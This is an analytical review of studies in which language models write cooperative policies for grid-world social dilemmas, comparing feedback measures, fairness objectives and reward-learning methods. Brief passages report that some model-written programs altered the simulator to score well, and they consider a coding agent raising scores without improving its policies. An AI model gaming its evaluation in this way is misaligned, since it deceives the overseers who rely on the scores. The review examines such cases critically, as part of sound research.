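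It is also unclear how often waste got that high. The excerpts don't show how either program calculates its waste level, so the two scales may differ. In Hughes and colleagues' original rules, waste never covers more than 40% of the river. If Gallego's version has the same cap and both programs measure waste as a share of the river, the bottom half of the table never applies.

The programs differ more clearly in how they aim. Under sparse feedback, a cleaner compares the four directions from where it stands and fires in the one with the most waste. Under dense feedback, it searches a nine-by-nine area around the centre of the waste for the best place to stand as well as the best direction. Each shot reduces reward by 1, so a group that has to clear 300 cells of waste in an episode loses 300 if each shot clears one cell and 100 if each clears three. That difference alone changes U by 0.2,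 and firing fewer shots also saves the cleaners time.

None of the four measures shows how well agents aim. The model might have inferred from a low sustainability value that the river was too dirty, then looked for a more effective way to clean it. It might also have improved the aiming regardless of the feedback. A few excerpts aren't enough to tell which happened.

In Gathering, the dense-feedback program divides the map into territories. It searches outwards from all active agents at once and assigns each cell to the agent that can walk there soonest, taking walls into account. The territories change as the agents move, so no agent is stuck with a distant strip of the map. Each agent goes to the nearest apple in its own territory or, if there are none, waits beside a site where one will regrow, and no agent fires.

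The sparse-feedback program divides the map into fixed vertical strips and adds several combat rules, including one for chasing opponents that have already been hit once. Every agent runs the same program, so any fighting is between copies and wastes time on both sides. Yet the combat rules seem to have lowered U only slightly. Gallego doesn't name the model that wrote this program, but under sparse feedback U fell by an average of only 0.01 for Gemini's programs and 0.06 for Claude's. The combat rules may rarely have applied.

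### Comparison with other methods

Gallego also tested three methods that do not revise the policy's code in response to feedback:

| Method | U in Gathering | U in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Hand-written walk to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| GEPA, with Gemini | 3.45 | 0.77 |
| Gemini's first programs, for comparison | 3.71 | 0.45 |
| Gemini with sparse feedback, for comparison | 4.58 | 1.79 |

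The Q-learning baseline is simple. It stores its estimates in a table and reduces the game to a few features, such as the direction of the nearest apple, which leaves 4,320 possible states in Gathering and 11,664 in Cleanup. Its training reward is half the agent's own reward and half the group's average, plus a bonus for cleaning. It trained for 1,000 episodes, while the agents of Perolat and colleagues began to recover from depletion in the commons game only after roughly 1,500. The language models' programs could read the entire map and use ready-made pathfinding functions. Their large lead over Q-learning is therefore weak evidence that writing programs beats reinforcement learning in general.

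GEPA had the same number of rounds and evaluations as the main method, but it revised the prompt and received only the mean return. Gallego compares its U of 0.77 in Cleanup with the 2.75 that Gemini reached under dense feedback. The fairer comparison is with the 1.79 reached under sparse feedback, which uses the same single score. In Gathering, GEPA did slightly worse than the average of Gemini's first programs. Letting the model see and edit its own code seems to matter more than the choice between one score and four.

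### How strong the evidence is

The five evaluations in a run all test the same program, so each average in the results table rests on three programs. If the feedback made no difference, all three dense-feedback programs would beat all three sparse-feedback programs one time in 20 by chance. In Cleanup, the dense and sparse ranges overlap for both models, so the dense-feedback programs may not all have beaten the sparse-feedback ones. Dense feedback had the higher average U in all four comparisons, which would happen by chance about one time in 16, though one of the margins was 0.01.

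Differences between the first programs also add noise. The runs were independent, so the model presumably wrote a new first program for each. In Cleanup, U ranged from −7.90 to 0.93 across Claude's first programs. With three runs per condition, one good or bad start can shift the average considerably. Starting both versions of the feedback from the same first program would have removed this variation.

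Gallego's later results are the best available check. In May 2026, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* used the dense-feedback loop as the baseline for a second AI system to improve. It kept the same Cleanup rules and number of agents as in March.

| Measure and model | Sparse, March | Dense, March | Dense, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 | 1.93 |
| U, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 | 0.86 |
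| E, Gemini | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| E, Claude | −0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Gemini's May averages are much closer to the March results with sparse feedback than to those with dense feedback. Claude's average U is below both. Claude's two dense-feedback averages differ by 0.51, more than twice the 0.23 difference between dense and sparse feedback in March.

The conditions weren't identical. In May, the models had a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of the largest budget available. This may have lowered the scores, though the relationship between budget and score isn't simple. When the second AI system adjusted the budget for Claude, it settled on 32,000 tokens in one run and 10,000 in another.

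Gallego also scored the May programs on seeds that had not been used to revise them. The March procedure scored each final program on the same seeds used to revise it, which can inflate the score of a program that happens to suit those seeds. The May averages are also noisy, since the paper reports only seven baseline evaluations across both games and both models. Gemini's best baseline result in Cleanup was 2.70, close to its March average.

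The May results show that the average can change by about as much as the claimed effect when the feedback stays the same. They don't refute the March finding, because Gallego did not rerun sparse feedback in May. The average for sparse feedback might have fallen just as far, leaving the advantage of dense feedback intact.

The Gathering baselines from May are not comparable with the March results, because the May game had four agents instead of ten. But one of them shows how uneven these programs can be. Claude's average U was 0.03, so the four agents together picked about 30 apples in 1,000 steps. The code had passed the 50-step test, so it ran without crashing, but it probably contained an error that kept the agents from reaching the apples. An error like that can outweigh any effect of the feedback.

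### Which part of the feedback helped

If the advantage in Cleanup is real, it could come from the three new numbers or from the definitions. Gallego attributes it to aliasing between too few cleaners and too many. The results fit this explanation, since he expected no such aliasing in Gathering and found almost no gain there. But Gemini's programs were already near the maximum in Gathering, so only Claude's results test the prediction, and they vary widely.

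The definitions might have helped even without the measured values. Gallego tried to keep information about the environment out of them, but they still mention the long-term supply of apples, fairness and conflict. Those mentions may lead a model to write policies that keep the river clean and share duties, even if it doesn't use the values. The feedback would then help by suggesting what a policy should address, rather than by showing what is wrong with the current one.

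Removing the measures one at a time would help separate these possibilities, but Gallego didn't do this. He proposes intermediate levels of feedback as future work, such as showing efficiency without equality. Adding efficiency alone would only restate the mean return, so it would be a useful placebo. Showing the measures' definitions without their values would also be informative.

Researchers could also test aliasing more directly by writing one Cleanup program with too few cleaners and another with too many, adjusting them until their mean returns match, and having the model revise each. If Gallego is right, a model with sparse feedback should often change the number of cleaners in the wrong direction, while a model with dense feedback should usually get it right. The test would need no long search and could run many times.

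Peace is missing from the published results, although the model received it. Gallego writes that dense feedback matches or exceeds sparse feedback on all metrics, but the table supports this only for the other three. The omission matters in Cleanup, where each hit with the penalty beam lowers the group's total return by 51. Gemini's total return per episode was 960 higher under dense feedback, and avoiding 19 hits would account for the whole difference. The published excerpts from Cleanup contain no fighting, so this is probably not the explanation, but values for P would have settled the question.

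Gallego found that programs which altered the simulator also scored well, so high values on the measures do not guarantee that the agents followed the rules.

### One program for every agent

Gallego's agents never face the individual temptation that makes Cleanup a dilemma, because one model writes the program for all ten. In the earlier example of a single cleaning shot, the cleaner lost 0.7 while the group gained 2, so a self-interested agent would not fire. But the shot raises the mean return by 0.2, so the model has a clear reason to make the agent fire.

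A single program can still produce something that looks like free-riding. If every agent walks to the nearest apple and none cleans, as in the hand-written baseline, the orchard stops growing. The cause is one author's poor planning, so a better plan is enough to fix it. If ten authors each cared about only one agent, they would also need a reason not to leave the cleaning to the others.

The cooperation that dense feedback produced would probably not survive that change. In the May baselines for Cleanup, the worst-off agent finished at −159 on average with Gemini's programs and −151 with Claude's. It would have finished at 0 by standing still all episode, as long as nobody fired at it, so anyone who controlled only that agent would have a good reason to rewrite its code.

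The adaptive cleaning schedule from March is also easy to exploit. It always assigns agent 0 to clean first. If agent 0 switched to picking apples, waste would build up until the program assigned agent 1 to clean, and then agent 2. Agent 0 would avoid cleaning and still eat the apples that the others' work made possible.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied model-written programs with separate interests. They asked three language models to write strategies in plain language, under either selfish or collective instructions, and then to turn those strategies into code. Each model produced 512 strategies of each kind per game. The researchers combined different programs in groups of up to 256 and measured each group's total reward, rescaled from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 1 (the highest).

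One of their games is a simple common-pool resource. In each of 20 rounds, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy player takes the whole share. What remains then grows. With *k* as the largest possible stock and *S′* as the stock left after the harvest, the next round begins with

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{k}\right),\ k\right)$$

If all players are restrained, half the stock remains and grows back to *k*. If all are greedy in the first round, they use up the stock and earn nothing afterwards. The researchers set *k* so that each player's share of a full stock is 4. Each player therefore earns 2 per round, or 40 over the game, if everyone is restrained, but only 4 in total if everyone is greedy.

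A single greedy player does much more damage in a small group. In a group of four, the greedy player reduces the next round's stock to 84% of the maximum. In a group of 64, the stock still recovers to over 99%. The greedy player takes twice as much as the others in both cases, so greed harms the player less in the larger group.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instruction chosen by users who earn more. In larger groups, this led to mostly selfish programs and low total reward. Competent code did not prevent this, because a model that could write a cooperative strategy on request could write a selfish one just as easily.

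*Self-play*, in which copies of one program play together, is a common way to test such systems. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) argues that success in self-play does not by itself show how agents will behave in shared settings. In its game, six players pay into a pool over ten rounds and risk losing their savings if the pool misses a target. When players copy successful strategies within a single group of six, the player that contributes least has the advantage. In a larger population that mixes at random, the player that contributes exactly its fair share does best when the risk of loss is moderate or high. A cooperative program's success therefore depends on which other programs it meets.

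Other methods write code for one side at a time. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read an opponent's program, write the best response it could and refine it using the results. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) evolves rule-based programs for multi-player games and leaves cooperative games to future work. An approach like Lin and colleagues' could test the Cleanup programs directly by having the model rewrite one agent's code while the other nine agents kept theirs.

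### No stock to deplete

Neither Gathering nor Cleanup has the regrowth rule of the commons game, so picking every ripe apple does no lasting harm in either. The experiment therefore can't show whether the four measures help a language model avoid depletion, the problem Perolat and colleagues used them to study.

The commons game would be a good place to look for aliasing, because a group can have a low mean return either by stripping the patches early or by being too cautious and leaving too many apples unpicked. The model would need to make the agents more restrained in the first case and less restrained in the second. S would be low if the agents ran out of apples early, and near the middle of the episode if they picked slowly throughout, so dense feedback should help the model choose the right correction.

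Research on smaller models suggests that reward can also fail to reflect an improvement. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to act as the agents rather than to write the policy. The models chose from a short menu of actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a patch of dirt. In Commons Harvest, training greatly increased the survival of apple patches while the reward stayed nearly flat. A policy author who saw only the mean return would have had little sign that the agents were now preserving the stock.

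Mao and Perrault found the opposite problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals. On one kitchen layout, the pair earned a high reward because one agent did all the work while the other stood idle. Equality would not have revealed this, because both agents received the same team reward, so their returns were identical and E would have been 1.

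## Choosing what to maximise: total output or the worst-off agent

In Gallego's March 2026 experiments, the language model always aimed for a high mean reward, and only the feedback varied. His follow-up study in May, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, varies the goal. A second AI system redesigns the policy-writing loop so that the resulting programs score well on either efficiency (U) or the lowest return of any agent. In Cleanup, harvests were large under both goals, but all the agents shared the cleaning only when the goal was raising the lowest return. When the goal was U, some agents did most of the cleaning and finished with heavy losses.

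### A loop around the loop

The inner loop is the policy synthesis loop with dense feedback, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the program. In the outer loop, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, can change the inner loop's prompt, feedback, helper functions, and settings such as the number of revisions or test seeds.

After each edit, the inner loop runs again, and software scores the resulting program on seeds that were not used to revise it. If the score beats the best so far by any margin, Opus keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the earlier files and tries something else.

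The design follows autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that lower the model's prediction error. Fortune (2026) reported Karpathy's claim that agents can optimise any metric this way if it is reasonably quick to evaluate. Both of Gallego's objectives meet this condition, since simulating a program on all its seeds takes about 15 to 30 seconds. Once people have chosen the objective, the agent decides how to pursue it.

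Equality (E) would have been a poor objective, because it can rise when everyone becomes equally badly off. Gemma's first Cleanup program, for example, had an E of 1.00 and a lowest return of −1,000. Maximising the lowest return, or maximin, does not reward that outcome. The lowest return also can't exceed the mean, so it sets a minimum for U:

$$U \ge \frac{N}{T}\min_i R_i$$

With ten agents and 1,000 steps, U must be at least 2.9 if the lowest return is 290, but a U of 2.9 does not ensure any minimum return for the worst-off agent.

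### What each objective produced

Gallego ran the outer loop 12 times. Eight runs were in Cleanup with ten agents, two for each combination of policy-writing model and objective. The other four were in Gathering with four agents, and all maximised U. The table gives the average for each condition, with the unmodified inner loop as the baseline.

| Game and policy writer | Objective | U | E | Lowest return |
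|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | baseline | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| | U | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| | lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet | baseline | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| | U | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| | lowest return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gathering, Gemini | baseline | 2.04 | 0.90 | 412 |
| | U | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Gathering, Sonnet | baseline | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0 |
| | U | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

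When the objective for Gemini in Cleanup switched from U to maximin, the group's total return fell by only about 40 per episode, from 3,200 to 3,160, while the worst-off agent gained about 500. The published averages and maxima imply that U was 3.15 and 3.25 in the two runs that maximised it, and 3.13 and 3.19 in the two maximin runs. Two runs per condition are too few to establish a difference in U as small as 0.04, but the difference in the lowest return is far larger than the variation between runs.

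For Sonnet, the total fell by about 550 and the worst-off agent gained about 375. Gallego attributes the loss to Sonnet's difficulty in turning strategic hints into complex coordination, such as rotating roles. But one of the two maximin runs did rotate roles, and it had the higher U, at 2.93, which implies a U of only about 2.21 for the other run. In that other run, all ten agents switched to cleaning together when the waste level passed 0.22 and went back to collecting when it fell below 0.08. Its lowest return was 200, compared with 154 under rotation. Most of the lost output therefore came from how this run shared the work, probably because nobody collects apples while everyone is cleaning.

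Whether Sonnet's exchange was worthwhile depends on how much weight the worst-off agent should have. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) places maximising total output and maximising the lowest return at opposite ends of a family of objectives set by a number α. At α = 0, the objective is the sum of the agents' expected returns. At α = 1, it is the sum of their logarithms, so doubling a small return counts as much as doubling a large one. As α grows without limit, the objective approaches maximising the lowest return alone.

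A middle setting can avoid the extreme rankings of maximin, which places four returns of 21 above returns of 20, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000. The sum of logarithms, one such setting, ranks the second group higher, at about 24 against 12. Gallego tested only the two ends of the family. In Cleanup, the logarithm would need adjusting because it is undefined for an agent whose total reward is negative.

### Fixed cleaners and rotating cleaners

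The programs that Gemini wrote for Cleanup show where the difference in the lowest return came from. In the best run that maximised U, the program assigns cleaning by agent number. Agents 0 and 1 always clean. Agent 2 joins them when the waste level passes 0.05, agents 3 and 4 at 0.15, agents 5 and 6 at 0.25, and everyone at 0.35. The low-numbered agents therefore always clean first. The worst-off agent finished with a return of −182.

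In the best maximin run, each agent's role changes every 50 steps:

$$\text{role} = \left(\text{agent number} + \left\lfloor \frac{\text{step}}{50} \right\rfloor\right) \bmod 10$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 10" means taking the remainder after division by 10. Agents in roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, each in its own third of the river, and agents in the other seven roles collect apples. At step 210, for example, agent 7 has role 1, because 7 + 4 = 11 and the remainder is 1. It therefore cleans until step 249. The first half of the episode looks like this:

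| Steps | Agent in role 1 | Agent in role 4 | Agent in role 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 50–99 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 100–149 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 150–199 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 200–249 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 250–299 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 300–349 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 350–399 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 400–449 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 450–499 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Each agent appears three times. The second half repeats the schedule, so every agent spends six shifts cleaning and fourteen collecting.

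Suppose an agent loses 10 reward for each cleaning shift and gains 27 for each collecting shift. If the same three agents clean for all 20 shifts, each finishes at −200, while the other seven finish at 540. Under rotation, every agent loses 60 from cleaning and gains 378 from collecting apples, so all ten finish at 318. The group's total is 3,180 in both cases and U is 3.18, but rotation raises E from 0.51 to 1 and the lowest return from −200 to 318. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to Gemini's averages.

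The example also shows why maximising U doesn't lead to rotation. Moving work from one agent to another leaves the total unchanged, while fixed roles are simpler to program and save the walk between the orchard and the river. If the objective is instead the lowest return, sharing the work raises the score.

Rotation involves more walking because each agent goes to the river six times per episode. Gemini's program shortens these trips by having agents collect apples in rows near the section of river they clean. An agent collects apples near the top of the orchard before and after it cleans the top third of the river, and the same pattern applies to the lower sections.

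Gallego credits the switch to rotation with the whole improvement in E and the lowest return, but the two programs also differ in how they clean. The fixed cleaners fire even if a shot will clear only one waste cell, while the rotating cleaners wait until it will clear at least two. Using fewer shots could have offset some of the extra walking, so the nearly equal values of U do not prove that rotation itself did not lower U. But the difference in firing alone could not have equalised the returns.

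The large negative returns also depend on the penalty for cleaning in Gallego's version of the game. Without it, an agent that always cleaned and never ate would finish at 0, barring fines. Maximin would therefore still favour sharing the work, but the worst-off agent would have less to gain.

Self-interested agents could easily abandon a rota, and Gallego's agents keep to theirs only because they all run the same program. The rota also relies on a shared step counter and a short walk to the river. Gallego acknowledges that these strategies exploit the structure of a simple grid world and may not transfer to settings where agents see only part of their surroundings.

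### Equality without a fairness objective

In Gathering, maximising U was enough to give E values of about 0.94 or more in all four runs. Gemini's agents averaged about 620 apples each, and the worst-off agent collected 582, so dividing the same total equally would have raised the lowest return by only about 40. Gallego ran no maximin experiments in Gathering, but they would have had little left to improve.

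The difference arises because the best total in Cleanup requires some agents to leave the apples and lose reward by cleaning, while the others collect the benefits. In Gathering, every agent helps the group most by collecting apples, since an idle agent leaves some unpicked. The programs divide the map into territories and send each agent to the apple it can collect soonest, counting both walking and regrowth time. This raises the total and gives each agent a similar share.

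The smaller group in Gathering is probably not the main reason for the high equality, because Gemini's refined programs in Gallego's March study also had an E of 0.97 in the ten-agent version.

Gallego generalises from these results to two kinds of dilemma. He argues that fairness needs a deliberate mechanism when agents must provide something and some give up more than others to do so, but that it follows from efficient coordination when agents must show restraint and all give up the same amount. The first claim fits Cleanup well. The second goes beyond the evidence, because leaving apples unpicked in Gathering only reduces the harvest. In the commons game, sparing the last apples in a patch means a loss for whichever agent is next to them, and agents may not share that loss equally. Testing the second claim would require a game in which agents can deplete the stock.

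### How the objective shaped the instructions

In Cleanup, Opus wrote an explicit fairness mechanism into the inner loop in all four maximin runs and in none of the four runs that maximised U. Three used rotation and one used the synchronised switching described above. If the objective had no influence, and four of the eight runs had such a mechanism, the chance that those four would be exactly the maximin runs is 1 in 70.

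The policy-writing models took rotation from their prompts rather than inventing it. In the best-documented Gemini run, Opus expanded the prompt from 165 lines to 325 and included the rotation formula almost exactly as it appears in Gemini's program. Opus also added an example of what to avoid, in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each. The prompt in Sonnet's rotation run contained a similar formula with a suggested shift of 100 steps, but Sonnet chose 50. According to Gallego, when prompts recommended rotation without suitable helper functions, the resulting programs mentioned rotation but failed to carry it out.

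Opus started with the same instructions under both objectives, apart from the name of the metric. The instructions suggested assigning roles but did not mention rotating them. Gallego concludes that Opus worked out from the scores alone that rotating roles raises the lowest return. That conclusion is too strong, because the instructions also defined maximin as raising the return of the worst-off agent. A capable model could infer from that definition, before seeing any scores, that nobody should clean all the time.

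Opus was the only coding agent in the outer loop, and Gallego describes testing others as the most important next step. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used a similar loop to compare four agent set-ups, which wrote software to detect and segment recitations of the Quran. A seemingly decisive gap in raw scores disappeared after the researchers told the agents about a held-out test. Literal memorisation of the data also disappeared, but the agents still differed in how well their software handled rare events. Another coding agent in Gallego's outer loop might therefore find different mechanisms, or look for ways to raise the score without improving the policies.

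Opus could have done the latter, since it could edit nearly everything around the test. Gallego inspected the final pipelines from all 12 runs and found no hard-coded action sequences, tampering with random numbers or settings fitted to particular seeds.

### From a list of measures to alerts

The dense feedback in Gallego's March study was a fixed list of measures, and the policy-writing model had to work out what they implied. Opus replaced this with feedback that depends on the latest results. Two alerts from the Gemini maximin run work as follows:

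- If the lowest return is negative, the feedback states that the agents are not sharing the cleaning fairly, tells the model to rotate the job and forbids permanent cleaners.
- If the lowest return is positive but less than half the mean, a milder warning asks the model to make sure that every agent takes a turn.

A program with a mean return of 320 and a lowest return of −211 would trigger the alert. One with a mean of 300 and a lowest return of 120 would trigger the warning, and one with a mean of 316 and a lowest return of 290 would trigger neither. Both checks compare returns directly, so they don't become erratic, as E does, when gains and losses nearly cancel out.

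These messages go beyond measurement because they include a diagnosis and a remedy, and the diagnosis can be wrong. If every agent cleans constantly and none eats, they share the work perfectly, but the lowest return is still negative. The alert's remedy would be rotation, when the agents actually need to clean less. A negative lowest return, too, can have more than one cause, and stating one interpretation as fact hides this.

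In a run that maximised U, Opus wrote a different kind of conditional message. Once U reached 2.5, Opus's feedback instructed the model to copy its current program and make at most one small change. This prevented unnecessary revisions, which had spoiled several good programs, but it also limited the chance of finding a better strategy.

Adding information did not always help. The log covers 100 evaluations across the 12 runs. Opus kept 47 edits and rejected 46, and Gallego classes the other seven evaluations as baselines. He sorted the rejected ones by apparent cause:

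| Apparent cause | Rejected edits |
|---|---|
| No identified cause beyond a lower score | 20 |
| Too many revisions of a working program | 11 |
| Too many hints or overly restrictive examples | 8 |
| Feedback overload | 4 |
| Deliberate repeat to measure random variation | 3 |

In the four cases of feedback overload, all from Cleanup runs that maximised U, the model received long diagnostics about individual agents or warnings against making the program worse, and then overcorrected. Gallego inferred the causes from Opus's notes and the pattern of scores but did not test the same edit with shorter feedback, so the cases are only weak evidence that feedback can become too detailed. They do show that a warning against regressions, which seemed to help in one run, can also contribute to overcorrection.

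### Luck in choosing what to keep

Any rule that keeps an edit whenever its score rises will sometimes keep one that scored higher by chance. In one maximin run, the same configuration produced a lowest return of 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another, so Opus raised the number of seeds from five to eight and then to twelve.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied this problem in language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths questions. Each loop kept the best-scoring rewrite if it beat the current instructions on a small set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds with the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions the loop never used. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points.

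Gallego's held-out seeds don't fully prevent this. They are new to the policy-writing model, but Opus uses the scores on them to decide which edits to keep, so the best score can still be partly luck. A lucky score can also block later improvements. Suppose a configuration that usually gives a lowest return of 200 happens to score 295. An edit that usually gives 250 would then probably be rejected, even though it is better. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in, though they could not establish how large its effect is.

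Random variation is unlikely to explain the main maximin result. Gemini's average lowest return rose by about 450 over the baseline, more than twice the gap of 195 between the two sets of seeds. When Gallego averaged all the programs written in each round of the outer loop, the lowest return in the maximin runs still reached roughly 200 to 275. But chance could easily explain smaller differences, such as that between U values of 3.20 and 3.16.

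A stricter rule for keeping edits may not solve the problem, because the alternatives that Hu and Tang tested did not reliably produce better final instructions. They found that scoring the starting and final versions on unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement. Gallego could do the same by running the baseline and final pipelines on seeds that Opus never used to choose an edit.

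### A smaller model did better under maximin

Gallego also ran each objective once with Gemma 4 26B, the smaller Google model.

| Objective in Cleanup | U | E | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10.0 | 1.00 | −1,000 |
| U | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Lowest return | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

The maximin run had nearly twice the U of the run that maximised U directly. Gallego attributes this to maximin pushing Opus towards structured coordination, such as rotating the cleaning and assigning apples by agent number. The structure also helped a weaker model organise the harvest. He suggests that fairness may be a better objective than efficiency for models below some level of ability, even if the aim is a high total.

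The best possible U can't be higher under maximin than when maximising U directly. If Opus had found the same program while maximising U, it would have kept it, because a U of 1.71 is higher than 0.87. Maximin therefore produced a higher U only because it happened to lead Opus's search to a better program. That can be useful in practice, but it doesn't mean that fairness and output always go together.

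*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives some independent support from reinforcement learning. In Cleanup with agents of different types, an objective based on proportional fairness produced fairer returns and higher efficiency than maximising the sum of returns. It also kept the agents from settling into highly specialised and unequal roles.

Gallego's other results show that a single run establishes little. He also used GEPA, the automatic prompt optimiser, with both objectives. With Gemini, maximin gave a higher average U (1.76 against 1.34), but the published figures imply that its two runs reached 2.76 and 0.76, a gap more than twice that between Gemma's two runs. With Sonnet, maximin gave a much lower average U (−0.63 against 1.04).

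In Gathering, maximin was unnecessary for Gemma. Ten rounds of the outer loop with U as the objective raised its programs' U from 0 to 2.44, close to the results of Gemini and Sonnet. E was 0.98, and the worst-off agent collected 580 apples.

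## How reinforcement learning studies train on the measures and amend them

Gallego's language models could pursue efficiency (U) or the lowest return because one author planned for all the agents. Independent learners have no such author, and each adjusts its behaviour using the rewards it receives at each step. A measure such as equality (E), however, can be calculated only after the episode ends. To train learners on a measure, researchers need a way to turn one number per episode into a reward for every action of every agent.

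### Learning a reward from ranked episodes

Caftory and colleagues do this with Multi-Agent Reward Prediction. They adapted it from a method for single agents, in which a model learns a reward from people's judgements about which of two recordings shows better behaviour. Here software makes the judgements, using whichever measure the researchers choose. In their version of the commons game, with five agents, training repeats these steps:

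1. The agents play an episode. Software computes the chosen measure, such as U, and stores the episode with its score. The store holds up to 5,000 episodes.
2. Each agent updates its own policy with the PPO algorithm. Its reward at each step comes from a neural network that all the agents share, and the game's own reward of 1 per apple plays no direct part.
3. Software draws pairs of stored episodes and labels the one with the higher score as better.
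4. The shared network, called the reward model, adjusts its predictions so that the better episode of each pair receives more reward in total.

The reward model reads what one agent sees and the action it takes, and returns one number. Adding these numbers over an episode x gives a sum s_x. The model then turns the sums of two episodes into a probability that x is the better one:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

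If the sums are 3 and 1, the model gives x a probability of about 0.88 of ranking higher. If the measure ranks y higher, training lowers the rewards predicted for what agents did in x and raises those predicted for what they did in y. Pairs with a large difference in score get more weight. If agents ate isolated apples in x and spared them in y, and y had the higher U, then over many such pairs, eating an isolated apple should end up with a lower predicted reward than eating one from a full patch.

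Caftory and colleagues tested two versions. The joint version adds up the predictions for all agents before comparing two episodes. The local version compares one agent's record from each episode and gives it the label of the whole episode, so a greedy agent in a restrained group counts as a good example. They expect this mislabeling to matter less when agents behave alike, as theirs tended to.

### Escaping the collapse

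Under every setting that Caftory and colleagues tried, PPO agents trained on the game's own reward overharvested and never recovered. With the learned reward and U as the target, both versions escaped the collapse. The curves for the new method average five runs per condition. The paper does not give the number of runs for the PPO baseline, and it presents its results as plots without tables of values.

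The joint model predicted less reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with apples on all four sides, a statistically significant difference consistent with the regrowth rule. For the local model, Caftory and colleagues found no significant difference between these cases, or between eating an apple and eating none. Its agents still avoided the collapse, so a reward that penalises taking the last apple cannot be the whole explanation.

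They suggest that the store of episodes helps. PPO learns only from recent play, which contains no examples of better behavior once every agent is greedy. The store still holds episodes from before the collapse. Deep Q-learning, whose agents recovered in the 2017 study, also learns from stored experience. Adding a similar memory to the PPO baseline would test this explanation.

The baseline also differs in its goal. When the target is U, the new method rewards agents for what the group collects, while the baseline rewards each agent only for its own apples. Agents could also be given the group's total directly as their reward, without a reward model. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents this way in their Commons Harvest. On the open map, the return rose from 67 with individual rewards to 420 with a common reward. The two studies use different implementations, so their results can't be compared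 directly, but a simple change of goal may account for much of the benefit that Caftory and colleagues found.

A common reward amounts to training on U, and it isn't always the best way to raise U. Guo and colleagues also varied how much an agent valued an apple that another agent ate, relative to one it ate itself:

| Value of another agent's apple | Return, Commons Harvest (open) | Return, Cleanup |
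|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 (common reward) | 420 | 970 |

In Cleanup, agents that valued others' apples half as much as their own collected almost twice as many apples as agents that valued all apples equally. Guo and colleagues attribute this to two problems with a common reward. An agent has trouble telling which of its own actions raised the total, and it can do well while others do the work. An accurate measure of the outcome can therefore be a poor training signal.

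### Training on two measures at once

In the local version, training for U alone raised the harvest, but E fell steadily. Caftory and colleagues then ranked episodes by U × E. The agents overharvested even more at first, but both versions eventually kept E high without reducing U. The researchers report that adding sustainability (S) or peace (P) to U likewise raised the added measure without lowering the harvest.

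They conclude that the reward model learned a group-level notion of equality, although it processes one agent's view at a time. It can't have learned equality in the literal sense, because whether the next apple makes the returns more equal depends on how much each agent has already collected, and an agent's view of nearby apples and rivals doesn't show that. The model can only reward behaviour that tends to occur in episodes with equal returns, such as keeping away from a crowded patch. That may work well when the agents are alike but fail when one has a lasting advantage.

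Training agents on a measure can also lead them to exploit its flaws. A group can reach the maximum P by never firing, and an E of 1 by eating one apple each. Multiplying by U prevents high scores from such small harvests, but it does not fix S, which rises when agents simply start late. Episode A from earlier, in which the group collects 400 apples steadily over 1,000 steps, has a U × S of 0.4 × 500 = 200. Suppose another group waits until step 400 and then collects 300 apples at a steady rate. Its average collection time is 700, and its U × S is 0.3 × 700 = 210. Agents trained on this product would therefore score higher by waiting, even though they would collect a quarter fewer apples.

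Caftory and colleagues call their method a proof of concept because they tested it in only one game, with identical agents. The ranking was also perfectly consistent because a formula produced it, whereas people who compare episodes disagree with each other and change their minds. One practical advantage over hand-designed rewards is that researchers can change the goal just by changing the measure that ranks the episodes and training again.

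### Counting the apples that are left

The sustainability measure, S, is based on when agents eat, so it can rise even as they empty the map. Guo and colleagues instead count the apples left on the map. Agents with individual rewards left about one apple on the open map, while those with a common reward left about 24. This count shows that the first group used up its resource, without any assumption about timing.

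The count of remaining apples has a different weakness, since it is highest when nobody harvests. Guo and colleagues trained a third group using social value orientation, with the target set so that an agent lost reward whenever it collected a substantial share for itself. These agents left about 38 apples, but their return was only about 255, compared with 420 for the common-reward group. They seem to have left apples for one another that nobody picked.

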